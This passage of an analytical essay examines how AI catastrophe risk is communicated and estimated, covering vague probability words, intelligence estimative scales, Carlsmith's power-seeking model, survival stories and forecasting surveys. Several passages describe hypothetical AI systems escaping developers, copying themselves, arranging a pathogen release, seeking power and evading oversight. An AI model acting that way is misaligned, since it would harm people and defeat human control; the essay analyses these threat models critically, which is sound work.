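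### The "zone of ambiguity"

Six days after the date on that paper, Anthropic rewrote its policy. It had originally planned to treat the crossing of a threshold as a public signal. The company would strengthen its own safeguards, then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic admitted that this plan had largely failed, because some models had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could say whether they had passed it.

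Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported the laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous. Such studies are also slow. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, when more powerful models were already available.

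Ambiguity was enough for Anthropic to strengthen its own safeguards because it had already committed to doing so whenever it could not rule out the danger, and because it found the burden reasonable. But in the company's words, its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A competitor that has not made the same commitment can ask for evidence that the models are dangerous, and Anthropic could only answer that it had no good evidence that they were safe. A competitor that claims the models are harmless is in no better position, because it would need the argument for low risk that Anthropic says it can no longer make.

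The ambiguity would also have made the old rule more demanding over time. As models start to pass the easy tests, a developer has a harder time ruling out that they have crossed a threshold, so it must apply the next level of safeguards to more of them. Anthropic feared that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the higher levels in place. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. For part of its plans, it adopted public goals and reports its own progress on them. These reasons are plausible, but a company competing for customers also has an interest in rules it can meet.

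OpenAI spent only 25 days in a similar position with Astra, most likely because testers can measure dangerous hacking skill almost directly, by giving the model real software on an isolated computer and seeing whether it breaks in. Testers in biology are not allowed to ask novices to build a real biological weapon, so they have to use harmless viruses, written plans and exam questions, and then argue about how much they can infer from the results.

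## How likely readers take "could" and "possible" to be

A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability has a threshold in mind and can state it. People who read in a newspaper that AI "could" cause a catastrophe see no threshold, so they have to guess how likely the writer thinks it is. Psychologists have studied such guesses in two ways. In a translation study, they give people a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last 3 hours" and ask what probability the speaker has in mind. In a "which outcome" study, they show people how often each outcome occurs and ask them to complete the sentence. The two methods give very different answers for "possible".

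### What a laptop battery can do

In the best-known task, people learn that a certain laptop's batteries last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, then fill in the missing number in "The battery will last for … hours" or "The battery can last for … hours". Over four experiments in *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that people said a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5. People used "can" for the top of the range whether the outcome was good or bad. But in a fifth experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes. Teigen and Filkuková warn of a "communication paradox", since speakers mostly use "can" for extreme, and therefore unlikely, outcomes.

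Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, tested how people interpret "possible" and how they use it. They asked 43 Norwegian psychology students what probability a speaker has in mind when saying that it is "possible" that a battery will last 3 hours. The average answer was 52.6 per cent. They also showed 50 people bar charts of battery lives, weight lost on a diet and the shrinkage of jeans, and asked them to complete "It is possible that …". Between 73 and 77 per cent chose the highest value on the chart. In earlier studies with the same kind of chart, the values people chose had occurred in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases, so a listener who took "possible" to mean an even chance would have overestimated their frequency at least fivefold.

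Those answers came from different people doing different tasks, but the same person can give both. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, describe an earlier study in which people looked at a range of sea-level forecasts. The participants picked a rise of 45 centimetres, which had a frequency of 10 per cent, as the "possible" one, and then put its chance at 50 per cent.

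Speakers who use "possible" for the highest value may be correctly stating an upper limit. When Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon let people add a qualifier to "It is possible that the battery will last …", more than 70 per cent of those who added one chose "up to". "Up to 3.5 hours" is true of these batteries but doesn't indicate how many of them last that long. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone may likewise be naming the worst outcome in a range that begins with minor accidents, but without the words "up to" the sentence doesn't make that clear.

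Speakers also choose which end of the range to mention. In one of the studies that Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen review, people told someone letting a flat the highest rent it could fetch, and someone looking for a flat the lowest rent it could cost. Similarly, "AI could eliminate millions of jobs" and "AI could create millions of jobs" may come from the same forecast. When Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova (2014), in *Verbal Probabilities*, asked people to infer the range of outcomes from what a speaker had said, the participants showed some awareness that speakers tend to describe the top of that range.

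### Is the word to blame?

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the word, but for their 2023 paper Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen let 114 British residents choose both the expression and the number in "It is … that the battery will last for … hours". Only 15 per cent of the answers named an extreme value. Most people picked the middle of the range, which was also the most common outcome, and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar. Only 4 per cent chose "possible". The preference for extremes therefore seems to depend on particular words, which people did not often choose when describing batteries.

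Participants still overestimated the probabilities. On average, they gave the outcome they had named a 64 per cent chance, although the chart showed about 30 per cent. The researchers had to discard more than a quarter of the sentences as nonsensical, but a second experiment, in which 121 Americans chose from lists, produced almost the same result.

In a later experiment, 225 people chose a range of battery lives, then estimated how many of the batteries on the chart fell within it and how probable it was. Their counts followed the chart closely (a correlation of 0.85), but their probabilities followed it only loosely (0.44), so misreading the chart does not explain the earlier result. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen explains a similar result by saying that people answer as if "probable" meant "average" or "most likely". They therefore give their best single guess a high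 probability, even though all the other outcomes together may be more probable.

The experiments do not show that "could" and "possible" mislead people more than other words. In one of them, people who chose "possible", "unlikely" or "certain" named more extreme outcomes than others did but were no more prone to overestimate how likely those outcomes were, although very few people used these words. "Could" is particularly dangerous because speakers can use it to name an outcome from the far end of the range, for which even a moderate probability is much too high.

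The last experiments in the 2023 paper suggest why such outcomes get so much attention. People judged predictions of extreme and middling outcomes equally correct, but found the middling ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting. An editor who wants an interesting headline therefore has a reason to prefer the extreme prediction.

Human extinction either happens or doesn't, so there is no middle value to choose, as there is for the number of hours a battery lasts. For such an event, the better guide is the studies in which people translate words into probabilities. Participants put "possible" at about 50 per cent on average, but individual answers vary a great deal.

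### Side effects, promises and doubts

Filkukova and Teigen (2012), in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, asked people how often products such as cosmetics and drugs have the effects that sellers say they "can" have. People thought that harmful side effects were more frequent than intended benefits. But their estimates for harmful and pleasant side effects were closer together, so harmfulness does not fully explain the difference. Perhaps people expect sellers to boast about benefits and to admit side effects only when they must. If so, "our AI system could cause serious harm" may sound more credible from the company that sells the system than "our AI system could cure diseases". Filkukova and Teigen did not test such sentences, however.

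In the same experiments, statements that a product "can" have a harmful effect put people off less than the corresponding statistics did, which suggests that vague warnings don't always alarm people more than precise ones. Statements that a product "can" have a good effect were generally more persuasive than the statistics. Someone promoting a product therefore has good reason to say "can" about both its harms and its benefits.

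Two expressions may also convey the same probability but lead to different decisions. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes an experiment in which people were asked whether they would advise a woman with migraine to try a controversial treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said they would, compared with only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain". People take both expressions to mean a probability of roughly 30 to 35 per cent. Among those who received a number, 58 per cent recommended the treatment.

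Teigen calls this property of words directionality. "Possible" directs people's attention to reasons why an event would happen, while "uncertain" directs it to reasons why the event would not. Two researchers who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 per cent can therefore give opposite impressions, without either saying anything false, if one calls a catastrophe possible and the other calls it far from certain.

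### Worse outcomes seem more probable

How people read a probability word depends partly on the event it describes. Earlier researchers attributed this to the base rate, meaning how often such events usually happen. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) found that severity also matters, with people taking the same expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. They suggested a "worry effect", in which a severe event draws people's attention to the higher probabilities within the word's range of meaning.

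Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed politeness instead. A doctor who is nearly sure that a patient has a serious illness may call it "possible" to soften the news. The patient knows that doctors do this, and so takes the illness to be more likely than the word alone would suggest. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), 810 French adults imagined a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and the same about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. The participants rated how well each probability from 10 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought.

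The best match was on average 59 per cent for insomnia and 67 per cent for deafness. Participants also said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to be tactful. Seventeen per cent thought he was being tactful about insomnia, and 60 per cent thought so about deafness. Those who thought he was being tactful about deafness put its probability at 74 per cent, compared with 55 per cent among those who thought he was unsure. The 295 people who thought he was unsure about both conditions gave them nearly the same probability, 57 and 56 per cent.

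This is good but not conclusive evidence that politeness plays a part. The participants decided for themselves whether the doctor was being tactful, so someone who already thought deafness probable may have concluded that he was softening the news. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news. That is reasonable in a test of severity, but it limits the result to people who agreed that deafness was worse.

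Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) varied severity while keeping the base rate fixed, and still found the effect. One explanation they favour is that it is usually worse to underestimate the chance of a disaster than to overestimate it, so people lean towards the higher figure. This would also apply to impersonal warnings, where there is no patient whose feelings need protecting. The evidence is less uniform than summaries suggest. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite Fischer and Jungermann's 1996 study of headaches and blindness as showing the effect, whereas Harris and Corner say that it found none.

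Severity may also affect how people react to numbers. In *The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997), people rated a numerical probability as larger when it concerned a hazard that could cause a catastrophe. Politeness cannot easily explain this, because people don't have to guess what probability a tactful speaker meant when the number is stated. But rating a figure as "large" is a different task from guessing the figure behind a word, so politeness may still explain how people interpret words even if severity explains how they rate numbers.

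It is hard to say how readers would take these words in a sentence about human extinction. Its extreme severity should raise their estimates, but it has never happened, and a low base rate should lower them. In the French experiment, severity added only 8 percentage points to an estimate that was already close to 60, so most of the estimate came from how people read "possibly".

### Sherman Kent and the fixed scales

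In March 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) office that wrote forecasts for the American government reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped to run the office, told a State Department official that he took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent (Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, quoted in Collins, 2018, *How likely is "likely"?*).

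In this case readers took the event to be less likely than the writer meant, whereas with the batteries they take it to be more likely. The writers had also agreed on a sentence without agreeing about the danger, and the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction from AI may have done the same.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent argued that analysts should use a few such expressions consistently. His essay opens with an officer's report on a new airfield. The officer states its position as a fact, says that it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" that the other side will extend its runways. Kent put the chance that the airfield was military at around 90 per cent. Caplan, in *Converting Ordinary Language to Probabilities*, reproduces the scale that came out of this work. The scale gives a number for each of five expressions and labels the whole region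 between impossibility and certainty "the general area of possibility". David Wark later surveyed how people understood such terms and, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about others.

Several organisations now have scales of this kind. The table compares Kent's scale with those of NATO, the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which Teigen sets out. It omits some intermediate steps, and the wording varies slightly between scales.

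| Expression | Kent | NATO (2016) | IPCC (2010) | EFSA (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest step below certainty | 87–99% | over 90% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 60–90% | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About even | 40–60% | 40–60% | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 10–40% | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Lowest step above impossibility | 2–12% | under 10% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
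| Possible, could | the whole range | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The IPCC's steps overlap, so an event with a probability of 99.5 per cent is "likely" as well as "virtually certain". More importantly for claims about AI, none of the three modern scales defines "possible" or "could". The IPCC still uses "can" and "could" repeatedly, as Teigen points out.

The IPCC also says that some things "cannot be ruled out". Its 2021 report gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1 metre for sea level rise by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave, including disagreement among glaciologists about collapsing ice cliffs. Barnes, writing about intelligence analysis in 2016, lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the expressions that are too indeterminate to be useful. That is true of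 the phrase on its own, but the IPCC put it next to a range with a stated probability, so readers could at least see that 2 metres was well outside what the IPCC expected. Teigen recommends the same combination. A sentence that says only that an AI catastrophe cannot be ruled out gives readers no such range.

Researchers who test these scales often find large gaps between a word's official meaning and what readers understand by it. For example, if forecasters expect the sea to rise by 50 to 90 centimetres, people tend to call a rise of 1 metre "improbable", though on that forecast it will not happen. Yet the IPCC's definition of "unlikely" allows a probability of up to 33 per cent. A scientist who tells the public that extinction by AI is "unlikely" may mean a one in five chance, while some listeners understand that it won't happen.

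The order of words and numbers affects how people interpret a probability. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the end of the range, as they did when they saw the word alone. When the number came first, this tendency disappeared, and their answers fell about equally above and below the correct one.

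### "Not inconceivable"

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton to put a number on the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton gave no useful number. He answered that it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more. Headlines then reported that the "godfather of AI" thought AI could wipe out humanity.

Taken literally, Hinton's words meant only that such an event was conceivable, which is close to saying that it was logically possible. In ordinary English, "not inconceivable" usually suggests a little more, that the speaker would not dismiss the idea. "Could" goes further, because it may also mean that there is a practical way for AI to do it. The headline also left out that Hinton had been asked for a probability and had declined to give one, so someone who saw only the headline might think he had volunteered a prediction.

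If readers treat "could" in such a headline as they treat "possible" in the translation studies, many will think that Hinton considers extinction about as likely as not. Some may infer a higher probability because the outcome is so terrible, or because they suspect an eminent scientist of understating the risk. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments described here were about batteries, jeans, illnesses and sea levels, not AI, and newspaper readers may already have firm views about Hinton or the technology.

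In December 2024, Hinton told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, though he may have thought differently in 2023. By that later estimate, a reader who took "could" to mean an even chance overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.5 to 5, and one who took "not inconceivable" to mean one in a million underestimated it by a factor of at least 100,000.

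## The argument from "not ruled out" to "likely enough to act on"

People who say that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe usually want somebody to do something about it. Getting from the possibility to the recommendation takes several steps, which speakers seldom spell out:

1. Nobody has ruled out an AI catastrophe.
2. So its probability is above zero.
3. So its probability is not negligible.
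4. The loss would be so great that any non-negligible probability of it outweighs the cost of precaution.
5. So we should take precautions.

Step 1 is easy to grant if it means only that nobody knows there will be no catastrophe. A critic who thinks a possibility needs some support from the evidence may still object. The defender can reply that the argument uses only this weak sense. That reply is fair as long as "not ruled out" does not mean something stronger by step 3.

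Step 2 is not strictly valid, since a possible event can have a probability of zero, as with the dart and the exact point it hits, and an event that nobody can exclude may in fact be physically impossible. The best reply is that the argument is about degrees of belief, and that it is a mistake to give a probability of exactly zero to something one cannot exclude. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after one learns the evidence E is

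P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever E is, so someone who began there could not learn from any warning sign. This is a good reason to accept step 2, but it gives only a probability above zero, and there is no smallest number above zero. Since nobody has ruled out survival either, all that follows is

0 < P(catastrophe) < 1

"Not ruled out" gives no useful lower bound on an outcome's probability, because half of any proposed minimum would also be consistent with it. The same is true of hoped-for outcomes. Nobody has ruled out that AI will help to cure every disease by 2040, but that does not establish a minimum probability for it either.

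### What counts as negligible

Whether a probability is negligible depends on the stakes. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, and that the loss has probability p without it. The precaution is worth its cost if pL > C, which means that the action threshold is

p > C / L

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss is 10,000, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.0001. Suppose the evidence places the probability somewhere between 0 and 0.01. At 0.01, the expected loss is 100, which is 100 times the cost of the precaution. At 0.00001, the expected loss is 0.1, and the precaution costs ten times what it saves. The range includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold, so it does not settle whether to act.

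Two ways of taking the middle of the range lead to opposite decisions, and the evidence does not favour either. The ordinary midpoint is 0.005, which is fifty times the threshold. If the range begins at one in a hundred million instead of zero, the ordinary midpoint is still about 0.005, but the midpoint in powers of ten is 0.00001, a tenth of the threshold.

A defender of the argument could better reply that someone who gives the top figure of 0.01 more than a 1 per cent chance of being right should pay for the precaution, even if she is sure that otherwise there is no danger. Her overall probability is then above 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A modest doubt can thus justify a cheap precaution, but she still needs a reason to give the top figure that much weight. From the fact that nobody has ruled it out, she can conclude only that the weight is above zero.

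In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest, Bates draws a more reassuring conclusion from wide ranges of uncertainty. He calculates a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, but he considers such averages misleading when the uncertainty about each step spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. Someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution still needs the average, although Bates's wording may describe his beliefs better, because the few cases in which the risk is high account for most of the expected loss.

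The formula also assumes that the precaution removes all of the risk. If it removes only a tenth, the threshold is ten times higher, at 0.001. A person who has shown that a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about may therefore not have shown that a particular precaution is worth taking.

### How a chain of "coulds" hides its product

Warnings about AI often chain several possibilities together. An AI system could escape from its developer, copy itself to other computers, earn money, pay people to equip a laboratory, and have them release a pathogen. Each step may be possible, but the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated as if the earlier steps had happened.

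| Probability of each step | Probability of all five | Compared with a threshold of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | about 5,900 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | about 300 times as high |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | a tenth as high |

The story is worded the same way in every row, but the results differ by a factor of nearly 60,000. A listener who hears five plausible steps may well find the whole story about as plausible as a single step.

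Multiplication can also give an estimate that is too low. Suppose that each of the five events has a probability of 0.5 on its own, but a common cause (say, a system far more capable than its makers realise) means that either all of them happen or none does. The probability of all five is then 0.5, not 0.03. There may also be many routes to the same catastrophe, so a critic who shows that one story is improbable has not shown that the catastrophe is. A hundred mutually exclusive stories with a probability of 0.00001 each add up to 0.001, which is above the threshold again.

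Reassuring stories also depend on a series of steps. Governments could notice the danger in time, agree on rules, and enforce them against companies that would rather not comply. An optimist who says this should also estimate the probability that all three happen.

### Three diagnoses of the slip

Yudkowsky, despite his own pessimism, has written two essays that bear on the move from "above zero" to "not negligible". In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?* he recalls telling a man who did not believe in evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 98 per cent of their DNA. The man suggested that this might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like two to the power of 750 million to one, and the man answered that there was still a chance.

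The man treated any number above zero as permission to keep his belief, much as step 3 treats any number above zero as a reason to worry. But he had just heard strong evidence that the chance was tiny, and there is no comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe. The anecdote shows that a probability above zero is not enough, without showing that the risk from AI is negligible. (Yudkowsky's figure is itself too extreme to be a sensible degree of belief. By the reasoning of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg about flawed safety arguments, the chance that he had made a mistake was far greater than one in two to the power of 750 million.)

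In his other essay, *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people. The police have no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective admits that nothing singles anyone out, then proposes that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane, since it could have been him. Without evidence, Snodgrass has about one chance in a million of being the murderer. To bring him to even odds, the police would need evidence about a million times as probable if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and the detective has made him a suspect before finding any.

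If the storyteller has no evidence for the details, a detailed story in which an AI system kills everyone with an engineered virus in 2033 resembles the case against Snodgrass, and so does one in which AI ends poverty that year. But somebody in Largeville did commit the murder, so the million suspects' probabilities of guilt add up to about 1. Nobody knows what the probabilities of the AI catastrophe stories add up to, so counting the stories doesn't tell us how probable a catastrophe is. The essay is a good objection to fixing on one scenario, but it leaves open how probable it is that some such scenario will come true.

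The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a related slip in "If and Then" (2007), a critique of speculation about the ethics of nanotechnology. An author begins with a technology that might exist one day ("if we can enhance the human brain …") and continues with a consequence that demands attention now ("… then we must decide who may have it"). By the second half of the sentence, a merely possible future has turned into something we must prepare for. If T is the technology and C the consequence, then

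P(T and C) = P(T) × P(C | T)

and the slip amounts to treating P(T) as 1. Nordmann's main worry was that such debates waste ethical concern, which he considered a scarce resource, on problems that may never arise.

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave research without ethical guidance. In her view, people should choose which issues to discuss by what they value most, rather than by how speculative the issues are. She is right that an unlikely technology may deserve discussion if much depends on it and waiting would be too late. However, her reply is about which issues deserve attention, and it does not raise P(T). Similarly, readers of claims about what will happen if anyone builds superintelligence should remember that those claims depend on someone building it.

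The orthogonality thesis, formulated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is another possibility claim in the case for existential risk. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system could have making paper clips as its only goal. Those who warn about AI use the thesis to answer people who think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be bound to behave well. It is a good answer to them, because a claim that something must happen is refuted by showing that it might not. But the thesis does not give the probability that a system will have harmful goals. Estimating that requires premises about how developers train systems and which goals the training tends to produce. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges claims that the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes entirely from definitions and interpretations of the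 thesis. This is too strong, since they also appeal to the behaviour of existing systems, but any argument that did come entirely from those sources would be seriously flawed.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2022). On their account, the standard argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They argue that this claim needs a notion of general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching whatever goals one has. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the argument is invalid, and if it means the same thing in both, at least one premise is false.

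Defenders can reply that a system can be dangerous without reflecting on its goals. If it were skilled enough at planning, persuasion and engineering, it might take control to pursue a goal it never questioned. This seems a strong reply if such skill is possible without the capacity to reflect. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. Even if defenders win this dispute, they will have shown only that the premises can be true together, and they will still need to supply a probability.

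### Attempts to supply the missing probability

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply it in a report that he circulated in 2021 and published the next year, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had occurred:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and understand their situation well enough to gain power (65 per cent).
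- There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
- It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
- Some of these systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
- The outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

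The product is about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. His method replaces each "could" with a number that a critic can challenge. The result is also very sensitive to those numbers. Someone who halved the three lowest (the two 40s and one of the 65s) would get about 0.6 per cent, while differing from Carlsmith by no more than a factor of two on any step.

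In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their chances of failing, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

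| Point of view | Chances of success (technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment, oversight) | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90, 90, 90, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50, 50, 50, 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10, 20, 50, 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5, 30, 20, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10, 10, 10, 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think that each survival story faces enough difficulties to make the strong optimist's view unreasonable, and that the probability of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". An optimist who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance still accepts a 20 per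 cent chance that extremely powerful systems will emerge. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 per cent, the optimist must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would prevent destruction if they do.

These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they cover a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and a loss of humanity's ability to make meaningful choices. Even small yearly risks add up over such a period, which is one of the paper's main reasons for doubting oversight.

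The survival-story method is useful for questioning optimists, because anyone who says "it will probably be fine" is relying on one of these stories or on some other, and can be asked how likely it is. But the numbers in the table are illustrations, and "at least 5%" depends on the judgement that moderate numbers are more reasonable than optimistic ones. The result also depends on how many stories one lists. If each story has an even chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 6.25 per cent with four stories and half that with five.

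Dung makes this objection in a commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of which do not share human goals. None of them can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single human has been able to subjugate everyone else. Adding "any other way of surviving" to the list would not help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios that nobody has considered. Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, while arguments such as Carlsmith's, which may omit some routes to destruction, give a lower bound. He recommends using both, and adds that if the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

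Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept in their reply that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. It would be strange, they argue, if he stayed away for a reason that was not on the list. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from experience why people miss parties, and we have no such experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

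An overlooked route can only add to Carlsmith's 5 per cent, but Dung can treat that figure as a lower bound only if Carlsmith's six numbers are not too high. Dung has shown which way each method errs when it leaves something out, but neither method provides a minimum probability that the evidence itself supports, which the five-step argument needs.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI". Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Cappelen and colleagues say their estimates fit well with such surveys, but their method can yield anything from 0.01 to 66 per cent, a range wide enough to fit most survey results.

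The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced lower figures. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.38 per cent.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the cost of the precaution. If the loss is 10,000 and the precaution costs 1, the threshold is 0.01 per cent. Both medians are far above that, so both groups should take the precaution. If the precaution costs 100, the threshold is 1 per cent, which lies between the two medians, so only the group with the higher median should take it.

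### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, take these tournament results as evidence that nobody knows how large the risk is. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds, and the reasons they gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

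Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can extrapolate from similar cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. She can derive a probability from a trusted model, as physicists do when they infer the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but there is no such model of technological progress and politics. Or she can offer a personal judgement and point to her record. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but that this would describe present AI and not the future systems people worry about.

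Their most original argument concerns forecasters' track records. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 per cent. The second exaggerates every danger less likely than that, sometimes enormously. Yet it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A good record on elections and wars therefore cannot show whether someone's 1 per cent estimate for extinction should have been one in a million.

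Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. This suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find this less persuasive, and leave it aside because advocates of restrictions are the ones relying on the estimates.

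They conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on risk estimates it cannot justify to the people affected. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks and are beneficial even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies raise it. The same reader asked why a good policy should have to be beneficial if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

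Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities partly because they let people see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of progress are useful, but they deny that success in predicting progress carries over to predicting extinction. The case of the two forecasters supports them.

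On balance, their essay makes it unreasonable to quote 5 per cent or 0.38 per cent as a measured figure. That does not mean policymakers can do without any judgement of likelihood. If they decline to pay 1 for a precaution that would prevent a loss of 10,000, they are acting as if the risk were below one in ten thousand, even if nobody has stated that number.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

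Step 4 can avoid this difficulty. If the loss is large enough, the threshold C / L becomes so small that almost any probability exceeds it. If the loss is infinite, every probability above zero exceeds it, and the argument can go straight from step 2 to step 5. Some people treat extinction almost as an infinite loss, because it would prevent all the human lives that might otherwise follow.

Such reasoning runs into a problem called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 and Bostrom popularised it two years later. In Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a stranger says, without any evidence, that something incredibly bad will happen unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying. But even if you put the chance that he is telling the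 truth at one in a trillion, the expected loss is more than five dollars if he threatens a loss worth more than five trillion. For any probability above zero, some threat is large enough that a person who always minimises expected loss has to pay.

Most people think that you should keep the money, but they disagree about why. One proposal is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If no loss counts for more than some maximum M, the threshold cannot fall below C / M, but then beyond a certain point, further deaths hardly matter. Another proposal is that the probability people assign to a threat should fall at least as fast as its size grows, because anyone can name a bigger number. This works well against muggers, but applied strictly it would also make people discount good evidence that a great deal depends on what they do.

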